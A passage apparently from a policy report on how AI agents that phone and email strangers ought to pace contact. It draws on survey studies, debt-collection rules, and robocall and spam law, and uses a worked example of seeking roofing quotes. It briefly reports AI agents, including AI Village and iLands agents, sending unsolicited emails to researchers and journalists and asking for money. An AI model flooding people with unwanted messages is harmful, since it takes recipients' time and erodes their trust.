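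Trying a different channel can help even if it is no more intrusive. After their nine emails, Brtnikova and colleagues posted paper questionnaires to doctors who hadn't answered. This added 16 percentage points to the response rate, partly because some of the email addresses were wrong. In some surveys, a further copy in a hand-addressed envelope added another ten points. The handwriting may have helped because it showed that somebody had made an effort. Agents should not imitate this sign of effort, since recipients would soon stop trusting it.

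Voicemails seem to achieve very little. The interviewers in the American rural survey left 60 and heard back from one person, who declined. One short voicemail can still be polite, because it lets the roofer know who called.

An agent should almost never contact a stranger's boss to put pressure on the stranger. The CFPB bars debt collectors from discussing a debt with most people other than the debtor, the creditor and their lawyers, so collectors can't pressure debtors through their bosses. An agent that only wants a favour has even less justification for doing so.

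### Silence, refusals and complaints

Someone who doesn't reply may not be interested, or may never have seen the message. In *Surveying End-of-Life Medical Decisions in France*, researchers phoned doctors who hadn't answered a survey and spoke to 5,421 of them. About 48% said they wanted to take part, 22% refused, and most of the others said they were already taking part. One in five of all the doctors said they wanted to take part but hadn't known about the survey. Some were probably being polite, since agreeing to fill in a form is easier than doing it. Still, the result is a good reason to allow one follow-up. A second is harder to justify, because someone who hasn't answered two messages is less likely to have missed both.

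Before following up, an agent should check that it hasn't overlooked a reply. The agent that wrote to Henry Shevlin never read his answer, so any reminder would have been for a reply he had already sent.

"I'm busy" is harder to interpret. About half of the 1,189 French doctors who refused said they were too busy, so the phrase is often a polite no. The CFPB lets a debt collector who hears it ask when would be a better time, but if the person says the time is inconvenient, the collector may not ask them to continue anyway. An agent could follow the same rule. If a roofer says he is on a ladder, the agent can ask once whether it may call later or email the details, and then hang up. If he names a time, it should call then; otherwise, it should treat his answer as a refusal.

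A clear no should end contact on every channel. Regulation F is narrower, because a debtor who says "stop calling" rules out calls but not letters. A draft order that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) circulated in September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, would also let a caller treat a refusal as covering only one category of informational robocall. Someone who stops payment reminders from their bank, for example, could still get its fraud alerts.

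That is sensible for a bank's customers, who may want some of its calls. A stranger has no wanted calls to miss, so an agent should interpret a refusal broadly. A refusal given to one agent should also apply to the operator's other agents, but permission should not. The CFPB likewise lets a debt collector rely only on consent the debtor gave it directly, not on consent given to the creditor.

When someone complains about an agent's message, the agent should stop writing to them, and the operator should pause similar messages to other people until a person has looked at them. Most annoyed recipients never write back, so one complaint probably means that several people were annoyed. The AI Village's agents had already sent hundreds of thank-you notes by the time people complained.

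| Response | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Silence | Check for a missed reply, then follow up once |
| "Not now", with a time | Try once at that time |
| "I'm busy", with no time | Ask once whether to try later, and otherwise treat it as a no |
| Clear no | Confirm it in one line at most, and put the person on the suppression list |
| Complaint | Stop, and pass it to a person who can answer for the agent |

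The one-line confirmation comes from the CFPB, which lets a collector confirm that someone has opted out of electronic messages as long as the confirmation contains nothing else. The rest of the table, except the question about a better time, is based on judgement.

### Emergencies, debts and public bodies

An emergency justifies more persistence. Suppose the homeowner's photographs show that the neighbour's chimney is about to fall onto the pavement. The agent should tell the homeowner to call the emergency services, then ring the neighbour, whatever the hour, and keep ringing. In the United States, callers generally need prior consent to use an artificial voice, but eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, which contains the FCC's rules, exempts calls made for emergency purposes.

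Urgency is easy to exaggerate, so an agent should check that a deadline is real and outside its principal's control. The CFPB applies a similar test to debt collectors. A collector who has just spoken to a debtor may have grounds to call again within the week if the creditor will charge a late fee tomorrow, but not if a "one-time only" discount expires tomorrow, because the collector could extend the discount. For an agent contacting roofers, heavy rain tonight passes the test, but the homeowner's wish to settle the matter before the weekend doesn't. Even heavy rain justifies a night call only to a roofer who advertises emergency repairs.

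Suppose a roofer has taken a homeowner's deposit and disappeared. He can't end the matter by saying no, but the agent still isn't entitled to ring him every day. Regulation F would not normally apply to a homeowner pursuing their own money, though its procedure is useful. Once a debtor refuses in writing to pay, a collector may write again only to say that it is giving up or to announce a remedy such as a lawsuit. The agent could similarly send one final notice with a deadline and then help the homeowner prepare a court claim.

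Unlike most recipients, a public body may have a legal duty to answer. British authorities normally have 20 working days to respond to a freedom of information request, so a reminder on day five is premature. If the deadline passes without a reply, the agent can send one reminder and then use the official complaints procedure. More emails to the same official would mostly delay other people's requests.

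### Counting from the recipient's side

An operator that limits only what each agent sends would repeat the mistake of counting calls separately for each debt, and such a limit might not have helped Jeff Sebo. Journalists received many of these emails too. Koebler reports receiving three more from iLands agents within a few hours of starting work on the article about them.

Operators should therefore also limit the total number of messages each recipient gets from all their agents. For a private person, one unsolicited message a week seems a reasonable maximum, though the number is a judgement. Under that limit, Sebo would have received only one email that week. iLands could have told the other agents that he had reached his limit, which might also have saved some tokens. Businesses that invite enquiries need a higher limit, preferably one they set themselves.

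The count should include people an agent disturbs by mistake. Under Regulation F, calls to a wrong number don't count as calls to the debtor. That is fair to the collector, but the calls still disturb the people who receive them. Software can enforce these limits before an agent sends anything, but only for one operator's agents, so each agent still has to start with few contacts.

### A schedule for the twelve roofers

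The agent can immediately rule out the two commercial firms and the retired roofer, which leaves nine. It should aim for three quotes, a cautious choice given the earlier estimates of four to six.

The agent should contact only three roofers at first. *Ad hoc surveys at the Robert Koch Institute* describes a similar practice at the German public health institute, which releases phone numbers to its interviewers in batches to use as few as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that six in ten roofers who get a request send a quote. If the agent writes to all nine, it gets 5.4 quotes on average, and the roofers spend 108 minutes on them. If it starts with three and adds others only to replace those who don't send a quote, it usually gets three or four quotes, which take 60 to 80 minutes. The homeowner waits a few days longer.

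The agent should pick the three firms at random from those that suit the job. If two hundred agents each contacted the top three search results after the hailstorm, three of the town's twelve firms would get two hundred requests each and the other nine would get none. With random choices, each firm would get about fifty, as many as when people made the calls themselves.

The waiting time comes from the Danish survey, where 58% of the answers arrived on the day of a mailing or the next day, and 82% within four days. Birkeland and colleagues seem to have counted by day of the week, pooling answers to the invitation and the reminder, so some late answers may look early. A roofer also needs longer to price a job than a volunteer needs to fill in a ten-minute form, so the agent should wait for a sign of interest and let the roofer say when the price will be ready.

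| When | What the agent does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | Checks opening hours, past refusals and the operator's count for each roofer | Judgement |
| Monday, in working hours | Sends three roofers a short request with a reply-by date, through the form or line each one offers | Trials support short messages and deadlines; the batch size is partly a calculation and partly judgement |
| Thursday | Follows up once with anyone silent, by the same channel and at a different hour if by phone; contacts enough new roofers to make up three | Surveys support one follow-up and roughly this wait |
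| The next Tuesday | Gives up on anyone from the first batch who is still silent | Judgement |
| When the homeowner decides | Sends one line to every roofer who answered but didn't get the job | Judgement |

Monday's request is based on trials reported by Edwards and colleagues, who found that a brief letter tripled the odds of a response to an online questionnaire compared with a detailed one, and that a deadline helped slightly. The request should also say that the sender is an AI, whom it is acting for, and how many roofers it is asking, so that a roofer can decide whether a one-in-three chance of getting the job is worth 20 minutes.

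When a homeowner chooses a roofer, the agent should tell the others who priced the job that the homeowner has chosen someone else and that no reply is needed. This is one more message for them to read, but they may be keeping a day free for the job. The agent shouldn't send this note to roofers who never answered, because they aren't waiting for anything. If a roofer responds with a lower price, the agent can pass it on to the homeowner and answer the roofer once.

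The agent stops approaching new roofers once three have sent or promised a quote, and it stops contacting roofers altogether when the homeowner hires one. If it has tried all nine and still has fewer than three quotes, it tells the homeowner, who can accept what there is or search a wider area. If a roofer doesn't respond, the agent contacts them one more time and then stops.

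## What have robocall and spam rules achieved?

Limits on when and how often to contact people help only if senders follow them. The United States has restricted automated calls since 1991 and commercial email since 2004, and Europe and Canada have tried stricter email rules. This gives us a long record of what makes automated senders hold back. Companies with reputations and money to lose mostly obeyed. Many other senders were hard to trace and even harder to fine, and filters have protected people from them better than lawsuits have.

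### Damages of $500 a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 requires callers to get consent before calling a mobile phone with a prerecorded or artificial voice or an autodialer. *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines an autodialer as equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence and dials them. Prerecorded advertisements to home landlines also need consent. A recipient can sue without proving any loss, for $500 per illegal call or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

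There is no good count of unwanted calls from before the Act, so nobody can say how many it prevented. But the damages add up quickly, which gives any company with assets a strong reason to be careful. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus, which sells weight-loss products, had placed about 1.85 million illegal prerecorded calls. At $500 per call, the damages came to $925 million. An appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider whether such a large sum was constitutional.

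Lawyers have also sued over breaches that hurt hardly anyone. The FCC once required an opt-out notice even on advertising faxes that the recipient had asked for. Anda, a drug company, faced a claim for $150 million because its faxes lacked the notice, although many of the pharmacies had agreed to receive them. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2017. In another case, Melody Stoops had bought at least 35 mobile phones to receive unwanted calls and sue the callers. A judge dismissed her claim in 2016.

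Stoops's plan to buy 35 phones made sense because $500 is far more than a minute of most people's time is worth. Nobody would do the same to collect the $2 bonds that economists have proposed for unsolicited email. If operators ever owe damages to the people their agents disturb, smaller sums would attract fewer lawsuits like Stoops's but would also deter operators less.

### One list for every telemarketer

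At first the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made each company keep its own list of people who had told it to stop calling. Someone who refused one telemarketer could still get calls from all the others. The FTC came to see this system as ineffective and too burdensome for consumers, according to *Telemarketing* (2005), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

In 2003 the two agencies opened the National Do Not Call Registry. People add their number once, and telemarketers must remove it from their own lists. Telemarketers must now check the registry for new numbers at least every 31 days. Charities, pollsters and political fundraisers are exempt, and under the original rules a company could keep calling a customer for 18 months after a purchase.

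The FTC hoped to cut telemarketing calls to registered people by about 80%, as Missouri had done with its own list. Early surveys were encouraging. American City & County's *Do Not Call Registry Is Working Finds Harris Poll* reports that 57% of 3,378 adults surveyed online in January 2004 said they had signed up. Of those, 25% reported no telemarketing calls since signing up and 53% reported far fewer. In another survey, which the FTC cited as proof of success, registered people averaged 6 calls a month, compared with 22 for unregistered people.

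GAO doubted the 80% figure because it relied on people remembering how many calls they had received at least three months earlier. One of the surveys also lacked a random sample, and the other had a low response rate. Comparing 6 calls with 22 relies less on distant memories and gives a reduction of 73%, but it assumes the two groups would otherwise have received the same number of calls. People who signed up had probably been getting more calls than most, so the comparison probably understates the effect. The registry almost certainly stopped many calls, though nobody knows the exact share.

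Complaints also suggest that most companies complied. Daily Research News reported that there were 150,409 complaints in the early months, when tens of millions of numbers were on the list, and that fewer than 45 companies had drawn 100 or more. This kind of rule suited the telemarketers of 2003 because they employed people in call centres, worked for sellers who wanted to stay in business, and could check the list cheaply. The government could fine them up to $11,000 per violation.

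The registry now holds about 259 million numbers, and people still file millions of complaints a year. *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (FTC, 2025) counts 5.0 million complaints in the 2021 financial year, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025. In 2025 people complained about robocalls twice as often as about live callers.

Far fewer companies now check the list themselves. About 45,000 organisations subscribed to it in the 2009 financial year, according to the FTC (2010), but between 9,400 and 12,100 a year did so from 2021 to 2025. Lawful telemarketing may have shrunk, or companies may have left the checking to contractors. Either way, the subscribers are the callers who mean to comply, and they are no longer the main problem.

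### Callers whom fines don't reach

Internet telephony made calls very cheap and made it easy to display a false number (spoofing). The FTC says cheap automated dialling led to a significant increase in illegal robocalls, even though the law against them had not weakened.

The usual estimates of robocall volume come from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, in releases such as *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail estimates that Americans received between 50 and 55 billion robocalls a year over the five years to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders and school closures. In July 2026, telemarketing and suspected scams made up 2.13 billion of about 4.35 billion robocalls, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The total for the previous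 twelve months was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022, but the monthly figure had risen by more than 15% since October 2025.

Between the 2021 and 2024 financial years, complaints to the FTC about robocalls fell by about two thirds, while the number of robocalls hardly changed. The FTC credits its enforcement, including lawsuits against internet phone companies that carried illegal calls. The FTC may be partly right if lawful reminders replaced some of the illegal calls. But phones have also become better at labelling and silencing suspicious calls, and people may have got tired of complaining. Operators should likewise be careful about taking credit when complaints about their agents fall.

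Since 2003 the FTC has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million, or a little under $18 million a year. At the July 2026 rate, Americans receive about 25 billion unwanted robocalls a year, so the FTC collects less than a tenth of a cent per call. But a well-known company that places illegal calls risks $500 per call, while a caller with a false name and no assets risks almost nothing.

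The FCC has even more trouble collecting fines. It must refer unpaid ones to the Department of Justice, which actively pursued two of the nine cases it received between 2018 and November 2023. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says that nobody collected any penalties in 2024, though the Congressional Research Service counts one recovery of $9.9 million that year. One company agreed to a $10 million penalty for facilitating billions of illegal calls but did not have to pay because it lacked the money.

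Many illegal callers are abroad. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, about half of the suspicious calls that phone companies traced in 2020 led to another country, and the share has fallen since. Distance makes callers harder to catch, but those in the United States are often hard to catch too.

Some callers can claim consent. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, requested health insurance quotes on 105 websites, using a different invented identity and phone number for each. The numbers had received fewer than 15 calls in total during the previous month. Over the next 60 days they received 6,819, or about 65 each, and one number received 593. The websites sell such requests to insurance brokers and others, and their forms ask visitors to agree to calls from the site or its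 marketing partners. The FCC tried to require separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025.

Vekaria and colleagues then tested whether opting out helps. They submitted details for another 105 invented people, randomly divided into three groups. On the fourth day, they phoned the companies to opt out the first group and added its numbers to the Do Not Call Registry. They opted the second group out by email and did nothing for the third. Both kinds of opt-out significantly reduced contact over the next 60 days, and the phone-based one worked faster, but neither stopped contact completely, and calls often resumed from new numbers. Similar websites collect requests for roofing quotes, so an agent that picks the wrong form could cause the homeowner it works for to receive dozens of calls.

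### Signing calls

Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to make callers traceable. It led the FCC to require a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the phone company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature. The signed record contains the caller's number, the phone company's name and a grade. An A means the company has verified both the customer and their right to use the number. A B means it has verified only the customer, and a C means it can verify neither, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

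Large phone companies had to adopt the system by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system gets credit for an 11% drop in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but finds its overall effect hard to pinpoint. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that Americans received 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, more than a year after the first deadline, and that many of them carried signatures. *Robocalls* (2026) says that researchers who were optimistic about the system in 2020 later published explanations of why it had failed to reduce robocalls.

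One reason is that the signatures work only on internet-based networks, and many smaller phone companies still use older equipment. Only about 45% of calls are fully signed. TNS (2026), a company that sells call analytics, found that the seven largest carriers signed about 85% of the calls they passed to other carriers, while the remaining carriers signed around 20%.

Another reason is that phone companies grade their own customers' calls and earn more when those customers place more of them. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an analysis of the ten companies considered the most prolific sources of robocalls, which found that 89.4% of their calls were graded A. Even an accurate A shows only that the caller has a right to use the number, not that anyone wants the call.

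The same document contains the more hopeful finding that 25 of the nearly 11,000 phone companies in the FCC's database accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in one analysis. Regulators can watch 25 companies much more easily than millions of callers. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies from the database, so other phone companies are no longer allowed to accept their calls. In November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026). Robocall volume reached a low two months after the 2025 removals and has since risen. This fits the usual pattern of callers finding another way to get calls through, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the removals caused the drop.

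Some callers may have switched to texting, which the signatures don't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

The fight against robocalls has also made it harder for wanted calls to get through. Calls without full signatures are more likely to be blocked or labelled as spam, which penalises honest customers of small phone companies. If a roofer who uses such a company calls a homeowner back about a quote, the homeowner's phone may label the call as likely spam. Even without that label, many people wouldn't answer. In a 2020 Pew survey, eight in ten Americans said they generally don't answer their mobile when an unknown number calls.

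### Opt-out and opt-in rules for email

The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, lets businesses email strangers until they opt out. Commercial emails must identify the sender honestly, include a postal address and offer a working way to unsubscribe. The sender must stop emailing anyone who opts out within ten business days of the request. *SPAM* (2011) explains that the Act also overrode state laws on spam. California was about to introduce a stricter law, and many people think this is partly why Congress acted when it did.

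In a 2009 study, Alex Kigerl examined about two million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 and compared monthly trends before and after the CAN-SPAM Act. The Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. Kigerl also checked whether the emails met three of the Act's requirements. Compliance with two didn't change, and compliance with the third fell.

Kigerl's sample consisted of spam, so it is weak evidence about ordinary businesses. In 2005, FTC staff signed up for emails from large online shops and then unsubscribed. About nine in ten shops honoured every request. The Act thus worked on email from known companies, much as the Do Not Call Registry had on their phone calls, but most spam came from other senders.

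Congress also asked the FTC to plan a do-not-email registry. The FTC advised against it in 2004 because nobody could reliably tell who had sent an email, and spammers could have used the registry as a directory of working addresses.

Under the European Union's opt-in rule, which took effect in October 2003, a business needs consent before it sends marketing email to a private person, unless the person is already a customer and the email is about similar products. For a study published in 2022, Kubicek, Merane and colleagues registered on 1,000 websites, collected about 5,000 emails and found potential violations of European rules at 21.9% of the sites. Most sites seem to have complied, but the researchers had given their address to every site, so the study can't show how many businesses email strangers without any consent.

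Canada's opt-in law of 2014 comes closest to a before-and-after test. Businesses that break it face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars, and before it took effect many wrote to everyone on their lists to ask for consent. Cloudmark, a company that sold email filters, reported that spam sent from Canada fell by 37% afterwards and that Canadians received 29% less email overall. Cloudmark had no comparison group, and recipients probably wanted some of the email they no longer received. The law was also supposed to let individuals sue, but the government suspended that part in 2017, shortly before it was due to begin, after businesses objected to the cost.

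These figures suggest that opt-in rules reduce email from identifiable businesses more than opt-out rules do. They don't show that either kind of rule restrains senders who hide their identity.

### Filters and complaint rates

Most people see little spam today, although the security company Kaspersky classed 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam and other harmful messages. Unlike legal enforcement, filtering doesn't require anyone to find the spammer or prove a case in court, and it works just as well on email from abroad.

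Spam filters work better when they can check where a message comes from. For a long time, anyone could put any address in an email's "from" line. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, can now publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email (SPF) and add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). The owner can also tell email services what to do with messages that fail these checks (DMARC).

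Unsubscribing has become easier too. Some security programs open every link in an email to check that it is safe, which used to unsubscribe people by accident. Senders added confirmation pages to prevent this, but the pages also discouraged people who wanted to leave. RFC 8058, a technical standard from 2017, lets the email program display its own unsubscribe button. When someone clicks it, the program sends a request that link checkers don't send, so no confirmation is necessary.

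In 2024 Google and Yahoo made these practices compulsory for bulk senders, which Google defines as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must use all three checks, let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click, and honor those requests within two days. They must also keep their complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.3%, and Google advises them to stay below 0.1%. A sender that breaks the rules may have its messages rejected or put in the spam folder.

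Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. This shows that senders complied with the technical rules, but people may not have received less unwanted email, because an unwanted message can pass all three checks.

The complaint rate deals with that more directly. Suppose a shop emails 6,000 recent customers and 4,000 old addresses it has collected over the years:

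| Group | Emails | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent customers | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Old addresses | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 43 | 0.43% |

The shop is over the limit, so even its recent customers may stop seeing its emails. If it drops the old addresses, its rate falls to 0.05%. Without the limit, the shop would have lost almost nothing by writing to those addresses. The limit gives it a selfish reason to leave strangers alone, because annoying 40 of them puts its most valuable emails at risk.

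The shop could also get under the limit by emailing its recent customers twice. If they complain at the same rate, it gets 46 complaints from 16,000 emails, or 0.29%, while the people at the old addresses are as annoyed as before. An operator could hide its agents' cold emails among thousands of welcome replies in the same way. Anyone who judges agents by complaint rates should therefore count emails to strangers separately.

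A sender's complaint rate can also fall because a filter has started putting its emails in spam folders, where people rarely report them. A lower rate may therefore not mean that the sender has improved.

### Law, filters, cost or identity?

The Do Not Call Registry and CAN-SPAM were both American opt-out rules that took effect within a few months of each other, yet telemarketing calls fell sharply and spam did not. The main reason was probably that most telemarketers in 2003 were companies that regulators could identify and fine, while spammers already worked through hijacked computers and false names.

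Cost explains much of what came later. Robocalls multiplied when calls became cheap, even though they were still illegal. But cost can't explain why telemarketers stopped calling registered numbers in autumn 2003, because calls did not suddenly become more expensive then. The law deters companies that have something to lose, and high prices help deter the rest.

Making senders identifiable isn't enough either, unless somebody acts on the information. Many illegal robocalls now carry a signature that shows which phone company vouched for them, and they still get through. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that many spammers relied on, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight. Spam volume took months to recover. That drop was much larger than any effect anyone has found for CAN-SPAM.

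Filters have worked better on email than on calls, partly because an email service can examine the whole message before anyone sees it. A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before the caller speaks, so it must rely on the number, the signature and the pattern of earlier calls.

### Which lessons apply to agents

Large operators of agents resemble the telemarketers of 2003. They can be identified, they have assets and customers to lose, and their software can check a list before every message. A shared registry of people who don't want to hear from agents would probably work on them. But the FTC's worry about a do-not-email registry, that people would use it to find working addresses, still applies. The registry should therefore let operators check only whether a particular address is listed, and limit how many they can check, so that nobody can download the list.

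Someone who runs a single agent from a home computer is more like a small robocaller. Neither a registry nor the threat of a fine that nobody collects will stop that person. But most such agents depend on a company for their model, email account or phone number, and these companies can cut them off, as internet providers did with McColo. An agent with its own mail server, like the one that wrote to Bruce Schneier, needs fewer of these companies, though Gmail and Yahoo can still refuse its messages.

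The rules for bulk senders would cover some agents but not others. If each of iLands' 77,508 active agents sent one email a week to a Gmail address, the platform would send about 11,000 a day, well over Google's threshold. An agent that uses its principal's personal Gmail account might send ten a day, so the rules wouldn't apply to it. Its emails would also pass all three authentication checks, because they do come from Gmail. The checks wouldn't show that a machine had written the emails or that a thousand similar agents were writing to the same people.

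Spam filters rely partly on seeing the same text, links or servers many times. Agents can write a different message to every recipient, and those messages look much like ordinary messages from strangers. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block legitimate ones, such as a student's question to a professor.

Complaint rates don't work for a single agent either, because it sends too few emails. Suppose an agent sends 20 emails a day and one recipient in 100 would report it, which is over three times Gmail's limit. On about four days in five, it gets no complaints. On the other days, a single complaint gives it a rate of 5%, but a considerate agent could get the same rate by being unlucky once. If an operator combines the results of 1,000 such agents, it gets about 200 complaints from 20,000 emails a day, which is enough to reveal the problem on the first day.

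## Which laws already bind agents that call and write?

Few laws mention AI agents, but older laws on robocalls, marketing and personal data already apply to much of what agents do. American law is strict about calls but lax about email. An agent needs a roofer's consent to call his mobile with an artificial voice, but it can email a thousand programmers to thank them without permission.

### AI voices on the phone

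The TCPA restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but doesn't define the term. In February 2024, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking. It rejected the argument that an agent that listens and answers is more like a live caller than a recording. The FCC acknowledged that some of these calls annoy nobody, but it wanted consumers to decide for themselves whether to receive them.

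The ruling covers only voices. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) points out that the ruling neither bans AI nor requires consent for using AI to write text. A telemarketer can therefore still read out an AI-written script.

The consent a caller needs depends on the phone line and the purpose of the call. Sales calls with an AI voice to mobiles and home landlines need written consent. Other AI-voice calls to mobiles also need consent, but not in writing. The consent rule doesn't cover ordinary business landlines. An agent that books a table or asks for a quote isn't making a sales call, because its principal is the one buying.

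| Call with an AI voice | Consent needed under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| Insurance pitch to a mobile | Written |
| Booking on a restaurant's business landline | None |
| Request for a quote to a roofer's mobile | Yes, though advertising the number probably counts |
| Question about a roof to the previous owner's home landline | None for the first three calls in 30 days |
| The same question to the previous owner's mobile | Yes |

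An agent can't always tell which rule applies, because people can move a landline number to a mobile. Since 1992 the FCC has treated knowingly giving out a number as consent to calls on it, but courts usually limit that consent to calls related to the reason the person gave the number. The nine roofers who invite requests for quotes have probably consented. The two commercial firms probably haven't consented to calls about houses, and the retired roofer's entry in an old directory is weak evidence that he has.

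When consent is doubtful, a call can cost more than it is worth, because damages are $500 per illegal call. If one call in twenty led to a successful claim, the expected cost would be $25 a call, more than the $24 that a sixth quote saves the homeowner on average.

EPIC, an American privacy group, wanted the FCC to separate simple informational calls, such as appointment reminders, from interactive AI calls, and to require explicit consent for the interactive ones. That rule would cover sales pitches, but also errands such as asking a roofer for a quote, which an agent can't do without a conversation. The roofer has more reason to object to a sales pitch than to a request for a quote.

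### Do courts have to follow the FCC?

For years, many courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the Act themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A company that uses AI callers can now ask a judge to reject the FCC's 2024 ruling.

An argument that AI voices are not "artificial" would probably lose in court, because the term describes them so well. A federal appeals court read the term to cover them in 2023, before the FCC did. The requirement of written consent is more vulnerable, since the Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the rule that it be in writing. In February 2026 another appeals court, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Bradford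 v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough for a prerecorded sales call. The same reasoning should apply to AI voices.

The FCC has been loosening its own rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes October 2025 proposals to simplify or remove several rules that the agency considers outdated. Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Delays TCPA Consent Revocation Rule, Again* reports that in January 2026 the FCC gave businesses until 31 January 2027 to start applying one refusal across all their brands. Until then, an operator whose agents call for several brands can legally treat a refusal more narrowly than a considerate caller would.

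An AI agent still can't ignore a refusal. Gryphon AI (2026), which sells compliance software, notes that callers must process refusals within ten days. The company also notes that in August 2026 a federal judge in Florida let a claim over an ignored "stop" request go ahead under an older provision.

In September 2026 the FCC also asked for comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, a political group, to allow political robocalls to mobiles without consent, including calls with AI voices. The National Consumer Law Center opposed the petition in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), warning of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic familiar voices.

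### The first lawsuits

People have begun to sue over AI callers, though their claims are all still allegations. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes two proposed class actions from November 2026 over calls that pitched Allstate insurance in artificial or prerecorded voices. *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice* (Richards, 2026) describes a suit accusing a bank of calling people who weren't its customers and continuing after they asked it to stop. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a Texas case against law firms that allegedly used AI calls to find clients.

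*Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) describes the case closest to an errand. The man suing the dealer didn't want to sell it his car. Like the homeowner, the dealer wanted to buy, but a buyer also needs consent to call a mobile phone with an AI voice. In 2018 a federal judge in Florida found that someone who had put his number in an advertisement for his car had agreed to a text from a company offering to buy it. Consent in such cases depends on whether the recipient invited offers, much as it does for the roofers.

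Even when an agent can legally call someone without consent, it may need consent to capture what they say. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports a growing number of wiretapping suits over voice agents and other AI products that capture conversations. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to its recording, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. An agent that calls a roofer has to process what he says in order to answer him, and many agents also keep a transcript. Asking his permission at the start would deal with most of this legal risk, though it would take a few more seconds of his time.

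### Email that sells nothing

CAN-SPAM, the American email law, covers only messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It has no minimum volume, so it applies even to a single email in which an iLands agent offers a stranger research for $25.

Claude Opus 4.5's thank-you note to Rob Pike promoted nothing, so the Act didn't apply. The AI Village could have sent him one every day without including an unsubscribe link. The Act also doesn't cover the questions that Henry Shevlin received, and it probably doesn't cover the Village's emails to charities and journalists, since the benefits tool and the puzzle game were free.

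Requests for donations are harder to classify. Someone who asks for a gift usually isn't selling anything, and the same seems true of an agent that asks for money to keep itself running. But that money would buy computing on a commercial platform, so the FTC could argue that the email promotes iLands' service. The argument is plausible, though it would be easier to make against the agents that offered paid work.

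Other American laws do little to fill this gap. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel sued him for trespassing on its computers, but California's Supreme Court ruled against the company in 2003 because the emails hadn't damaged the computers or slowed them down. The court did not count the time Intel's employees lost as an injury to the computers. This kind of claim therefore doesn't protect recipients' attention, which is most of what an unwanted email takes from them.

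Extending CAN-SPAM to all email would be difficult, because the US Constitution protects non-commercial speech more strongly than advertising. In 2008 Virginia's Supreme Court struck down the state's spam law because it also prohibited anonymous political and religious bulk email. A law that only required senders to respect refusals would have a better chance in court, since the US Supreme Court upheld a similar right to refuse postal mail from a sender in *Rowan*.

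### Marketing and personal addresses in Europe

The consent rules for email in the EU and Britain also cover only marketing, but Britain's Information Commissioner's Office defines marketing broadly enough to include appeals for money and the promotion of causes. An organisation therefore needs consent before its agent emails a stranger's private address in Britain to ask for a donation. A thank-you note wouldn't count as marketing, and neither would a homeowner's request for a quote.

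The British rule protects individuals and sole traders, but not limited companies. An agent that sells advertising needs consent to email a roofer who is a sole trader, but not to email an incorporated roofing firm. In 2025 Parliament raised the maximum fine for breaking these rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Data protection law goes further, because it applies whatever the message is about. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain's version of it, an email address that identifies someone is personal data even if anyone can find it online. An organisation needs a lawful reason to collect it, often a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the person's own interests. It must also tell the person where it got the address, at the latest when it first writes to them. In December 2024 the French regulator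 fined Kaspr, a company that sells contact details, €240,000 for collecting them from LinkedIn, including those of users who had limited who could see them.

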